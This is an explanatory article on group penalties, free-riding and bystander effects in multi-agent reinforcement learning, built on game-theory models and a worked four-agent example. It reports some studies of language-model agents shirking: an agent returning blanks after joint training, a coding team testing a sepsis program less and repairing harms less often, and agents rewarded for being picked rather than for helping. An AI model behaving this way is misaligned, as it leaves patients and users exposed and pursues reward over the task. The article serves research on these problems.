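# Group punishment and free-riding in multi-agent reinforcement learning

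## Shared penalties, free-riders and bystanders: the basic ideas

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. Researchers use it for teams of robots, simulated economies and, more recently, groups of language models working on a shared task. When one agent causes harm, the designer has to decide which agents to penalize. A shared penalty falls on every agent in the group whenever any member causes a harmful outcome. Writers on law and economics also call this collective punishment or a collective sanction. The designer doesn't have to find the agent at fault, and every member has some stake in preventing the harm. However, a shared penalty also punishes agents for things they did not do, and each agent may still leave prevention to the others.

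### How agents learn, alone and together

A single learning agent goes round a loop. It observes the state of its environment (the position on a chessboard, say), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A penalty is a negative reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, a mapping from each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Its goal is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

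G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The agent does not need to represent what the reward is for. After a penalty, it has a record only of its recent actions and the low reward that followed, not of anyone's carelessness.

When several agents share an environment, the next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all their actions. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate one consequence with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should learn to play paper. But A is learning too, and as soon as it starts playing differently, what B learned is out of date. Researchers call this the moving-target problem.

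Credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared outcome, is harder still. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources and share every point. Agent A sees a resource and mistakenly walks away from it just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. Both receive a positive reward, so A's learning algorithm makes A more likely to walk away again. A shared penalty can likewise make a careful agent less likely to be careful next time, because the agent takes a loss when its partner is careless.

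A setting is fully cooperative when all agents receive one identical team reward, so that no agent can raise its own return without raising everyone else's. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of language-model agents this way, with a "CEO" agent hiring up to eight specialists. The training signal for all of them came from the group's total reward, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Average scores over 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% before the reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps. So a group can improve without a training signal that separates individual contributions, at least when, as here, all the agents run on the same model weights and none has a reward of its own.

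In a mixed-motive setting the agents' interests overlap without coinciding. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use a simple form of it, in which agent *i* receives

u_i = R(a_1, …, a_N) − c_i(a_i).

R is a reward that all N agents share, and c_i is a private cost that depends only on agent *i*'s own action. A shared penalty can appear in both fully cooperative and mixed-motive settings. If taking care has no private cost and the penalty is the same for all, every agent has the same payoff and the group is fully cooperative. The motives become mixed when the careful agent bears a private cost.

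### Who pays for the harm

Suppose one agent in a group of four causes a harm, and the designer has set the penalty at 12. The table compares a shared penalty with three other arrangements. The figures for peer punishment are only illustrative because the members themselves decide whether to use it.

| Arrangement | Offender loses | Other members lose | Who must identify the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
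| Shared penalty | 12 | 12 each | nobody |
| Individual penalty | 12 | nothing | the designer |
| Divided penalty | 3 | 3 each | nobody |
| Peer punishment | 3 | 1 for the punisher, nothing for the others | a member of the group |

An individual penalty falls only on the agent that the designer judges to have caused the harm, and that judgment can be wrong. Shared and divided penalties both penalize agents that did not cause the harm, but the shared penalty takes a total of 48 from the group, while the divided penalty takes 12. Under the divided penalty, each agent's portion shrinks as the group grows.

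In peer punishment, a group member gives up some of its own payoff to reduce that of a specific other member. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, simulate it as a beam that one agent can fire at another within range. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, distinguish direct punishment, in which an agent punishes its own interaction partner, from third-party punishment, in which it punishes another agent for conduct towards others. Because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, a member may cooperate but leave the punishing to the rest, which is called second-order free-riding.

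A shared penalty also punishes innocent members of the group, but sometimes the designer has no choice because they can trace the harm only to the group. For example, a regulator may know that one of the factories along a river polluted it, but not which one.

In other cases the designer could find the culprit, but only by paying for an investigation. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, compare fining one suspect with fining the whole group when the offender is known only to be one of *n* people. Fining everyone is certain to punish the offender and saves the cost of an investigation, but it also punishes *n* − 1 innocent people. They find that group punishment is never the better option when the aim is deterrence. An enforcer with no evidence can deter equally well by fining one randomly chosen member *n* times as much, and one who can gather evidence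 does better by gathering it. Group punishment can be better only when the aim is to fit the punishment to the crime and detection is poor. Saving on detection is therefore a weaker argument for group punishment than it looks, provided that a single member can pay the larger fine.

That comparison concerns one potential offender, and the other members can do nothing about the offence. The more popular argument for shared penalties assumes that they can. Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, quotes the view that members are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals", and that the threat of a sanction gives them a motive to do so. The standard example is the Grameen Bank, which lends to villagers in small groups. As *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) explains, each borrower guarantees the others' loans, an arrangement known as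 joint liability. Neighbours can see who is creditworthy and who is working hard, which the bank cannot. The same article notes that most writing that makes this argument concentrates on the benefits and, with few exceptions, ignores the harm to the innocent. The argument is also harder to apply to artificial agents. Villagers can watch and pressure one another, but a learning agent may see only its own part of the environment and have no action that affects a careless partner.

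### The public goods game

Economists study the temptation to let others do the work with the public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount g_i into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m*, a number greater than 1 but smaller than *n*, and shares it equally among all players, whatever each of them gave. Player *i* ends up with

π_i = e − g_i + (m/n)·(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n).

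In a game with four players, each player starts with 20 tokens and the multiplier is 2. If everyone gives everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each player receives 40. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the pot of 60 becomes 120 and each player receives 30. The fourth also keeps its original 20, so it finishes with 50 and the others with 30. A player gets back only half a token for every token it gives, so each does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Everyone giving nothing is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own.

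Chapkovski's experiment added penalties to this game. People played in fixed groups of three, with 20 tokens each per round. With a probability of one in three, a computer checked whether anyone had contributed 10 tokens or fewer. Under individual sanctions, anyone who had done so lost 7 tokens. Under collective sanctions, the whole group's earnings fell if at least one member had contributed that little. Each version came with and without a final stage in which players could punish one another, so the experiment also tests whether penalties from outside the group make members police each other.

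### Free-riding, laziness and standing by

An agent that does nothing useful may be doing nothing for quite different reasons, and researchers often run them together.

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide while saving one's own effort or resources. Qu and colleagues describe a simple game in which two players each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working subtracts 0.4 from a player's reward. A player who works gets 0.6 whatever the partner does, while an idle player gets 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for one player to work and the other to idle. Unlike in the public goods game, the job gets done, but the work is divided unfairly. The team also trained agents in a small kitchen world. The agents shared rewards for picking up an onion (1 point) and placing it in a pot (10), but were penalized individually for each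 movement (0.2) and each collision (2). Under a standard method in which each agent updates its own policy, training always ended with one agent avoiding movement and collecting the points its partner earned. When two of these idle agents from separate training runs were paired, they got little done.

Contributing can reduce an agent's reward even when the game has no explicit deduction for it. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) uses a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In one trial with six independent learners, five relied on a single cleaner. The river stayed dirty, few apples grew, and all six agents received low rewards.

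A lazy agent learns to contribute little because the team's reward comes from its partners' work. This can happen even when contributing carries no individual penalty. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-player football team whose only reward is the number of goals. One player becomes the better scorer first. The weaker player's shots are then worse for the team on average, so it learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to become good. It gains nothing by stopping, since shooting carried no penalty and both players would receive more reward if it had learned to shoot well.

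Free-riding can also arise between language-model agents that share the same weights and the same final reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied such a pair, in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After joint training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or merely summarised the planner's text, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues trace part of this to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each conversation by its number of turns. Of two equally successful conversations, the shorter therefore tends to have more influence on the model, and early in training the conversations with a lazy agent were the shorter ones. An economist's account based on private costs would have missed this cause. Removing the division reduced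 the laziness but did not end it.

In the bystander problem, several agents could each stop or report a harm, but each leaves it to the others. Social scientists explain this by diffusion of responsibility, in which each member becomes less ready to act when responsibility is spread over a group. The term also has a more formal sense, which concerns who could have prevented a harm and does not settle whether anyone becomes less willing to act in a group. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute. Either factory could have saved the fish by itself, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other.

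Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured how willing language-model agents were to intervene. They asked the agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. A team of one manager and eight coders, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, tested the finished program less often than a single agent on the same model did, and was less likely to try to repair a harm once it had found one. The coders mostly kept to their assigned work, which is often desirable. Nothing in this task made a coder worse off for intervening, but in settings where intervening does, a bystander may also be a free-rider.

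### Four agents and one penalty

These ideas are easier to compare in a small example with four agents, who act at the same time without seeing each other's choices. Each agent can take care, which reduces its reward by 1, or be careless, which doesn't. A careful agent never causes harm, while a careless one causes harm with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If any harm occurs in a round, all four agents receive a penalty F, which is applied only once even if more than one agent caused harm. The designer sees only whether harm occurred.

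With *k* careless agents, the chance that no harm occurs is 0.8 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of a penalty is 1 − 0.8^k. That comes to 0 when everyone is careful, then 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and finally about 0.59 when all four are careless. The expected payoffs are

careful agent: −1 − F·(1 − 0.8^k)

careless agent: −F·(1 − 0.8^k).

The example resembles a public goods game in which care is the contribution and a lower risk of the penalty is the shared benefit. It differs in that each additional careless agent adds less to the risk than the one before, whereas a token in the pot is worth the same however many others give. How large F must be to make care worthwhile therefore depends on what the other three agents do.

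An agent is free-riding if it skips care to avoid losing 1 from its payoff and relies on the others to prevent the penalty. If being careful takes nothing from its payoff, that motive disappears, because care then improves every agent's expected payoff for any positive F. An agent that is still careless after training under those conditions is lazy. The bystander problem can arise only if agents have another action available, such as pressing a button that stops a partner's mistake before it does harm.

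## What a shared penalty gives each agent reason to do

### Solving the four-agent example

Taking care reduces an agent's reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it saves the agent more than 1 in expected penalties. Suppose that *k* of the other three agents are careless. The chance that no harm occurs is 0.8^k if the fourth agent is careful and 0.8^(k+1) if it isn't. Its care therefore lowers the risk of a penalty by the difference, 0.2·0.8^k, and care pays when

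F · 0.2 · 0.8^k > 1.

The table gives the expected saving for three sizes of penalty.

| Careless agents among the other three | Care lowers the risk by | Saving if each agent loses 1.5 | Saving if each loses 6 | Saving if each loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.128 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.02 |

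With a penalty of 6, an agent whose partners are all careful saves 1.2 by taking care, which is more than care costs. If one partner is careless, the saving falls to 0.96, which is less than the cost. The game therefore has two equilibria in which agents don't randomise, one where everyone is careful and one where everyone is careless. If exactly one agent is careless, that agent would gain by taking care, while each of the other three would gain by becoming careless.

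Each of the four agents has an expected payoff of −1 when all are careful and about −3.54 when all are careless. But if the others are careless, an agent that starts taking care incurs a loss of 1 to reduce its expected penalty by only 0.61. If an agent expects each of the others to be careless with probability *z*, taking care improves its expected payoff when 6·0.2·(1 − 0.2z)³ is greater than 1, which means that *z* must be below about 0.3. An agent can therefore have good reason to stop taking care even when its partners are careful most of the time.

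With four agents, "all careful" is an equilibrium only if the penalty exceeds 5, and "all careless" stops being one only if the penalty exceeds about 9.8. The first threshold stays at 5 in larger groups, but the second rises to about 37 for ten agents and 347 for twenty. A full penalty on everyone therefore gives an agent as much reason to take care in a group of twenty as in a group of four, provided the others are careful. It is much less effective at getting a large group to take care when nobody already does.

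Dividing the penalty is worse. If the four agents split the 6, each loses 1.5, and being careful never saves an agent more than 0.3, so each does best by being careless whatever the others do. The designer could restore the incentive by raising the total to 24, but then each agent would lose 6, as under the shared penalty.

If the designer always found the culprit, an individual penalty of 6 would mean that taking care lowered an agent's expected penalty by 1.2, whatever its partners did. The shared penalty gives a weaker incentive because the designer applies it only once per round, so care doesn't lower an agent's penalty in a round when a partner causes harm anyway. Penalizing every agent 6 for each harm would also remove the bad equilibrium. The designer would need to count the harms but not identify who caused them.

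Whether agents exploit careful partners depends on how their efforts combine. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), a theoretical paper on how to pay teams, distinguishes between complements, where one member's harder work gives colleagues more reason to work, and substitutes, where it gives them more reason to free-ride. Care in the four-agent example is a complement, because the group is sure to escape the penalty only if all four are careful. The danger there is that agents give up when their partners are careless. If one agent could prevent every harm, for example by checking all the work, prevention would be a substitute, and each agent would be tempted to leave it to another, a situation economists call the volunteer's dilemma.

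### Moral hazard in teams

Moral hazard is the temptation to make less effort, or take less care, when others bear part of the consequences. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) asked how to pay a team when nobody can observe its members' individual efforts. The answer depends on whether the members' pay has to add up to what the team produces.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on that article, states the result precisely. Each of *n* agents chooses an effort a_i, which has a private cost v_i(a_i), and together they produce an output *x*. A sharing rule pays agent *i* an amount s_i(x) that depends only on the output, and it has to distribute exactly what there is:

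s_1(x) + s_2(x) + … + s_n(x) = x for every x.

Efforts are efficient if they maximise output minus the total cost of effort. Holmstrom proved that no sharing rule of this kind makes efficient efforts an equilibrium.

In the proof, one agent reduces its effort slightly, and output falls by a small amount ε. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs an agent just what it produces, so the shirker saves about ε. To deter it, the rule must reduce its pay by at least that much. Any other agent could have caused the same fall in output, and nobody can tell which one did, so the rule must reduce every agent's pay by about ε, or nε in total for n agents. But total pay can fall only as much as output does, which is ε.

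For example, suppose two workers produce a total output of a_1 + a_2, and effort *a* subtracts a²/2 from a worker's payoff. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2. If they split the output equally, each receives 1, for a payoff of 0.5. But under an equal split a worker receives only half of anything extra it produces, so it stops at an effort of 0.5. Output is then 1, and each worker's payoff is only 0.375.

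A group penalty fixes this. Suppose each worker earns 1 if output reaches 2, and both earn nothing if it falls short. A worker whose partner puts in 1 can save at most 0.5 by shirking, but would lose its pay of 1, so full effort by both workers is now an equilibrium. The scheme works because the workers forfeit the whole output if they miss the target even slightly. Someone outside the team has to take that output, and Holmstrom argued that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

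Breaking the budget is easier with artificial agents. Rewards in training are numbers in a program, so a designer can subtract 6 from each of four agents without anyone having to receive the 24. If the agents hold real money, such as deposits they forfeit after a harm, someone again has to receive it.

### Objections to the group penalty

The two workers have other equilibria besides the efficient one. In one, both stay idle, because if one worker does nothing, the other would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. In another, one worker contributes 0.6 and the other 1.4. They reach the target, and neither gains by changing its effort, but after the cost of effort the first is left with 0.82 and the second with 0.02. A group penalty can therefore get a team to its target and still leave one member free-riding on another. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse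 teams*, describes both responses, noting that an agent that expects a partner to shirk may shirk as well or may work harder to make up for it.

In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) look for schemes in which work is the only equilibrium. Their principal divides the agents into monitoring teams and sees a signal of each team's joint performance. The principal must use all of its monitoring capacity to rule out the bad equilibria, but not if work need only be one equilibrium among several. The best teams are equal in size and mix agents who find effort more burdensome with agents who find it less so. The four-agent example shows why smaller teams help. If the designer could trace a harm to one of two pairs and penalised only that pair, a penalty above 6.25 would remove the careless equilibrium, compared with 9.8 for the group of four.

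Another objection is that agents can lose only what they have. If a careless agent caused harm once in a hundred rounds instead of once in five, the penalty would have to exceed 100 to make it worth giving up 1 to be careful. Rasmusen shows that risk-averse agents can sometimes be deterred from shirking without an outsider. Under a "scapegoat" contract, when output is poor, one randomly chosen agent loses everything it has and the others share the proceeds. Under a "massacre" contract, everyone is punished except one randomly chosen agent, who receives all the proceeds. Both contracts balance the budget, and they deter shirking because a shirker exchanges a certain payment for a gamble. The massacre contract is the riskiest gamble available, so it works whenever any other budget-balancing contract does. Neither would deter a standard learning agent, which maximises its expected return and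 is indifferent to risk, because shirking would on average lose it only its share of the missing output.

The outsider also creates a problem because it profits when the team fails. Suppose the outsider collects everything the two workers produce if they fall short of 2. It could pay one of them 1.1 to work very slightly less, collect almost 2 and keep about 0.9. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, offer this temptation as one reason firms supervise workers more often than they use such schemes, even though the schemes would save the expense of supervision. Without an outsider, the workers would want to abandon the contract after a bad result and divide whatever they had produced. A designer who only adjusts reward numbers during training doesn't profit from a penalty, so bribery is less of a worry.

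Accidents are a problem for trained agents too. Holmstrom's group penalty relies on the assumption that output depends only on effort, so that a shortfall proves somebody shirked, but some shortfalls are due to bad luck. Rauh (2018) points out that even an employer who sees each worker's own output, but not their effort, will punish some who were unlucky. A shared penalty punishes the whole group for one agent's bad luck.

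Accidents also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a careful agent in the four-agent example still causes harm with probability 0.02. Four careful agents are then penalized in almost 8% of rounds. With F at 6, taking care reduces an agent's expected penalty by 6·0.98³·(0.98 − 0.8), or about 1.02, instead of 1.2. With a fifth agent, the reduction would fall just below 1, and an agent would do better to be careless even if everyone else were careful. The shared penalty therefore loses its one clear advantage in large groups, an incentive that does not shrink as the group grows.

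### Repeated play when nobody can tell who cheated

Agents that meet repeatedly can also enforce care by withdrawing cooperation in later rounds after a bad result. If they can all see each other's actions, they lose little reward by using this threat, because they can aim it at the agent that deviated and never have to carry it out if it works. They lose much more when they can see only a noisy joint result.

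A lecture on repeated games from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a game in which two players each work or shirk. They receive 2 each if both work and 0 each if both shirk. If only one works, the shirker receives 3 and the worker −1. After each round, both see a good or bad signal. The chance of a good signal is *p* if both work and a lower *q* if one of them shirks, whichever one it is.

Suppose they agree to work until a bad signal appears, and then, with some probability, to shirk for ever. The agreement has to make the extra risk of a bad signal, p − q, costly enough to outweigh the 1 that a shirker gains in the current round. But players who always work will also see bad signals, with probability 1 − p, and will sometimes punish each other for nothing. With the mildest punishment that still deters shirking, each player's average payoff per round is

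2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, this comes to about 1.67, so each player loses a sixth of the value of cooperation. The formula doesn't include the discount rate because more patient players can punish less often but lose more from each punishment, and the two effects cancel. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) likewise points out that in pacts to share security information, a noisy public signal can set off punishment even though every member has complied.

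Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, proved that this kind of loss can be unavoidable. Their two partners choose efforts a_1 and a_2, and neither sees the other's choice. The project succeeds with probability a_1 + a_2, capped at 1. Each partner gains 1 from a success and loses d·a² for an effort of *a*. When *d* is 2.8, partners who meet once each choose an effort of about 0.18 and have an expected payoff of about 0.27. If both chose an effort of 0.36, each would have an expected payoff of 0.36. Repetition recovers only part of the difference. If the partners discount the future at all, no equilibrium of the repeated game gives them an average payoff above 0.30, however patient they are.

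In the best equilibrium, each partner puts in 0.5, which is more than the efficient effort but makes success certain. After a single failure, both would return permanently to the one-shot effort. If they chose the efficient effort, the project would fail by chance in about 29% of rounds, and the partners couldn't tell those failures from ones caused by shirking.

Radner and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing a partnership with an employer-worker relationship. A person whose effort is hidden must be better off after a good result than after a bad one. If only the worker's effort is hidden, the employer can receive whatever the worker loses, so the loss isn't wasted. If both partners' efforts are hidden, both must lose after a bad result, and nobody is left to receive what they lose. Holmstrom's theorem has the same accounting problem, but with money in place of future cooperation.

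In an article published in 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin worked out when players can avoid the waste. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) summarises the condition as requiring, roughly, that the public information allow the "statistical identification" of a deviator. A deviation by any player must change the probabilities of the public signals, and change them differently from a deviation by any other player. Given this and a technical condition on the possible payoffs, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full efficiency.

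Suppose two workers run a factory. When A shirks, deliveries are mostly late, and when B shirks, parts are mostly faulty. After a late delivery they can move to an arrangement that favours B at A's expense, and after a faulty part they can do the reverse. One worker gains what the other loses, so their combined payoff doesn't fall. They will sometimes penalise the wrong worker, but each still has a reason to work as long as the odds of each problem depend on who shirks.

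A signal with only two values can't do this, because the condition requires at least three possible signals if each player has two actions. The signal in the four-agent example, "harm" or "no harm", fails because carelessness by any of the careful agents would raise the chance of harm by the same amount. A designer who also recorded where each harm occurred might satisfy the condition, even with unreliable records. An exact record sometimes makes statistics unnecessary. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* consider three workers whose output doesn't depend on luck. If output falls to a different level depending on which worker shirked, the team can identify the shirker from that level and fine that worker for the benefit of the others.

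Agents may still struggle to identify the culprit from what each of them sees. In *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017) study how to construct strategies that identify the deviator. A targeted punishment requires the deviator's identity to be common knowledge among the others, meaning they all know it, all know that the rest know it, and so on. They proved that no algorithm can solve this construction problem in every case when players can't observe the overall state of the game. An algorithm does exist if the players see the state but not one another's actions.

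### Punishing an unidentified cheat in multi-player bandits

*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) presents a learning algorithm designed around group punishment. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and learns each arm's average reward from experience. Here M players choose at the same time, and any who pick the same arm collide and receive no reward. The model comes from radio, where each arm is a channel and two devices that transmit on the same channel block each other.

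Players can learn faster by pooling their estimates. They have no separate line of communication, so they use collisions as a code. A player sends a 1 by deliberately colliding with the receiver and a 0 by staying away. A selfish player can interfere by causing extra collisions, perhaps to make the others underrate the best channel and leave it free.

The algorithm detects altered messages by having the receiver repeat each one to the sender. By colliding, a cheat can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0. If the message 100 arrives as 110, the receiver repeats 110, and the cheat can only leave it alone or change it to 111. Either way, the sender sees that it doesn't match 100. But a collision doesn't show who caused it, so the players punish everyone, themselves included, for the rest of the game.

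A cheat can earn more under punishment than it did by cooperating if the other players punish it in the obvious way, by choosing channels at random so that it keeps running into them. With three players and five channels whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, players who cooperate take turns on the best three and earn an average of 0.45 each. If two of them start choosing at random, the third can stay on the best channel and find it free 64% of the time, for an average of 0.576.

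Boursier and Perchet therefore have the punishers choose good channels more often. Write μ_k for the average reward of channel *k*, μ̄ for the average that a cooperating player earns, and β for (1 − 1/K)^(M−1). Each punisher picks channel *k* with a probability of at least

1 − (β·μ̄/μ_k)^(1/(M−1)),

or zero where that is negative. In the example β is 0.64, and each punisher spends at least 43% of its time on the best channel. The cheat then finds it free 32% of the time and earns 0.288. No other channel pays it more, so it loses at least 36% of what it would have earned by cooperating.

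The full algorithm has further protections against false reports. Two players act as leaders who collect everyone's estimates and start the punishment if their information doesn't match. For each channel, they discard the highest and lowest estimates and average the rest, so one player can't distort the result with an extreme figure. Boursier and Perchet proved that the most a player can gain by deviating grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero. The group's total shortfall from the best possible assignment also grows slowly.

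This works better than punishment in the partnership game because the alarm is much more reliable. Honest players don't corrupt messages, so they never trigger the punishment, apart from rare errors during the start-up phase. In the partnership game, bad luck also triggers it. A spiteful player could still trigger the punishment to hurt the others, but it would lose reward too. In the example with five channels, it is guaranteed to lose at least 0.18 units of its own reward for every unit it takes from another player, apart from a small allowance.

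But if players see only their own rewards and can't detect collisions, no algorithm can be both efficient and safe from selfish players. When a cheat permanently occupies the best channel, the others can't distinguish that channel from one that gives no reward, so they learn to avoid it. Punishing a cheat also requires knowing what it values. If channels are worth very different amounts to different players, the group can't tell which ones to block, because it doesn't know whose preferences matter. Boursier and Perchet extended the method to cases where these differences are small, and left the general case open.

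### Free-riding equilibria and strategic risk aversion

The players in the bandit game follow a strategy that its designers proved to be an equilibrium, but agents that learn by trial and error may reach a different one. Qu and colleagues looked for a change to the agents' objectives that would remove equilibria in which one agent works and its partner idles. They measure free-riding as the difference between two players' private costs at equilibrium. If one player's expected cost of effort is 0.4 and the other's is zero, the degree of free-riding is 0.4.

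Their remedy is strategic risk aversion, which makes each agent cautious about what its partners might do. The agent evaluates its strategy x_i as if an imaginary adversary could replace its partners' actual behaviour x_−i with some worse behaviour *p*:

min over p of [ U_i(x_i, p) + (1/τ)·KL(p, x_−i) ].

U_i is the agent's ordinary expected payoff, and KL is a standard measure of how far *p* departs from the partners' actual behaviour. With a larger τ, departures count less against the adversary, so the agent prepares for worse partners. The agents also choose with a little randomness, so even a hard-working partner sometimes fails to work.

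In their two-player game, one worker is enough, and working subtracts 0.4 from a player's reward. If the partner works 95% of the time, an ordinary agent expects 0.95 from idling and 0.6 from working, so it idles. For a strategically risk-averse agent, idling is worth only about 0.58 with τ at 5 and 0.30 with τ at 10. Working is still worth 0.6, because a player that does the job itself doesn't depend on its partner.

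Qu and colleagues proved a general version for two-player games in which both players share a reward and have the same private costs. For every such game there is a constant C such that, if τ is greater than C/δ², no equilibrium has a degree of free-riding above δ. Halving the free-riding that the theorem allows therefore requires τ to be four times as large.

Some risk aversion can even raise the agents' payoffs. In another of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target, and each loses more reward the more force it uses. Without risk aversion, each robot supplies a third of the force needed to reach the target, although both would do better if each supplied two-fifths. Moderate risk aversion moves them to two-fifths, but more than that makes them use too much force.

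The experiments compared agents trained alongside an adversary of this kind with agents trained by an ordinary method, independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). In the kitchen game, IPPO had always left one agent idle. With risk-averse training, free-riding in that game disappeared as τ increased, and the pairs also earned more reward. In a game of tag, where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, IPPO again produced policies that relied on a partner. The risk-averse chasers scored slightly lower than the IPPO chasers when playing with the partners they had trained with, but did better with new partners or against a new runner.

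Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of language models to debate school mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. They then paired models of different sizes that had trained separately. Risk-averse training improved every pairing, from 60.5% to 62.2% in the weakest case and from 71.1% to 84.8% in the strongest. These results show how well models cope with an unfamiliar partner, and a model can cope badly without free-riding. The kitchen game is better evidence about free-riding, because the idle agent visibly leaves the work to its partner.

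The same remedy could backfire under a shared penalty, because caution about partners can lead a whole group to be careless. With a penalty of 6 and three careless partners, a careful agent expects −3.93 and a careless one −3.54. An agent that prepares for its partners' worst behaviour will therefore be careless, even if they are in fact careful. Qu and colleagues' definition wouldn't count four careless agents as free-riding, because they all have the same private cost of zero. In the kitchen, an agent that doubts its partner has a reason to pick up the onion itself, but in the four-agent example it has a reason to be careless, since it can't make up for anyone else's carelessness.

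## How agents learn from a penalty that does not say who caused the harm

The calculations so far assume that an agent knows how much its own care lowers the expected penalty. A learning agent has to discover this from experience. A shared penalty makes that difficult, because the agent loses the same amount whether it or a partner was careless.

### The policy-gradient update

Many multi-agent systems learn by policy gradients. After each episode, agent *i* changes its policy by

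θ_i ← θ_i + η · G · ∇ log π_i(a_i | o_i).

θ_i is the set of adjustable numbers in the agent's policy, usually the weights of a neural network. π_i(a_i | o_i) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took, a_i, given its observation o_i. ∇ log π_i is the direction in which to change θ_i to make that action more likely. G is the return, which is the same for every agent, and η is the learning rate, which scales the change to θ_i. If an episode has several steps, the agent adds up the ∇ log π_i terms from all of them.

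Suppose careless agents still cause harm with probability 0.2, but taking care is now free and every agent loses 6 for each harm anyone causes. The agent's policy is a single number *p*, its probability of taking care, which starts at 0.5. At that value, ∇ log π_i is 2 if the agent took care and −2 if it didn't. When a partner causes the only harm in an episode, G is −6, so *p* changes by −12η if the agent took care in that episode, making it less careful, and by +12η if it didn't.

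Over many episodes these undeserved changes cancel out, leaving only the effect of the agent's own behaviour. The partner is as likely to cause harm when the agent is careful as when it is careless, so the partner's harms raise *p* as often as they lower it. The agent's own carelessness adds 0.2·6 = 1.2 to the expected penalty, so *p* rises by an average of 1.2η per episode, whether the agent has one partner or ninety-nine.

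The same is true in general. For a given situation, the team's expected return J is a sum over all possible joint actions:

J = Σ π_1(a_1) · … · π_n(a_n) · G(a_1, …, a_n).

Only π_i depends on θ_i, and its derivative equals π_i · ∇ log π_i. Therefore

∇_i J = E[ G · ∇ log π_i(a_i | o_i) ],

where E is the average over everything the agents might do. The right-hand side is the agent's average update, apart from η. So each agent moves, on average, in the direction that most improves the team's return, given how the others currently behave. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, credit Peshkin and colleagues with showing that a team's learning problem splits up in this way.

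The result depends on every agent having the same return. If taking care lowers an agent's reward by 1, that loss enters its own return G, and the update improves the agent's own payoff instead of the team's, so the incentive to free-ride remains however well the agent learns.

Rewarding only one agent can teach it the wrong behavior. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which several language models answer a question and a router picks one answer to submit. Suppose the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's otherwise, and both answers are correct. The team would do equally well without agent 1. But if only the selected agent receives the reward, agent 1 earns 0.8 on average and has an incentive to get picked even when its partner's answer is better. A reward shared by the whole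 team doesn't have this bias, but according to Ben-Gal and Tong, it makes each agent's update depend on chance variation in the other agents' performance.

### How the noise grows with the group

If the losses add up, the common return is

G = −(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n),

where h_j is the loss that agent *j* causes. When these losses are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of G is nσ². An agent's own losses contribute σ² of that, or 1/n of the total. The error in an average over T episodes is proportional to √(nσ²/T), so T has to grow in proportion to *n* to keep the error the same.

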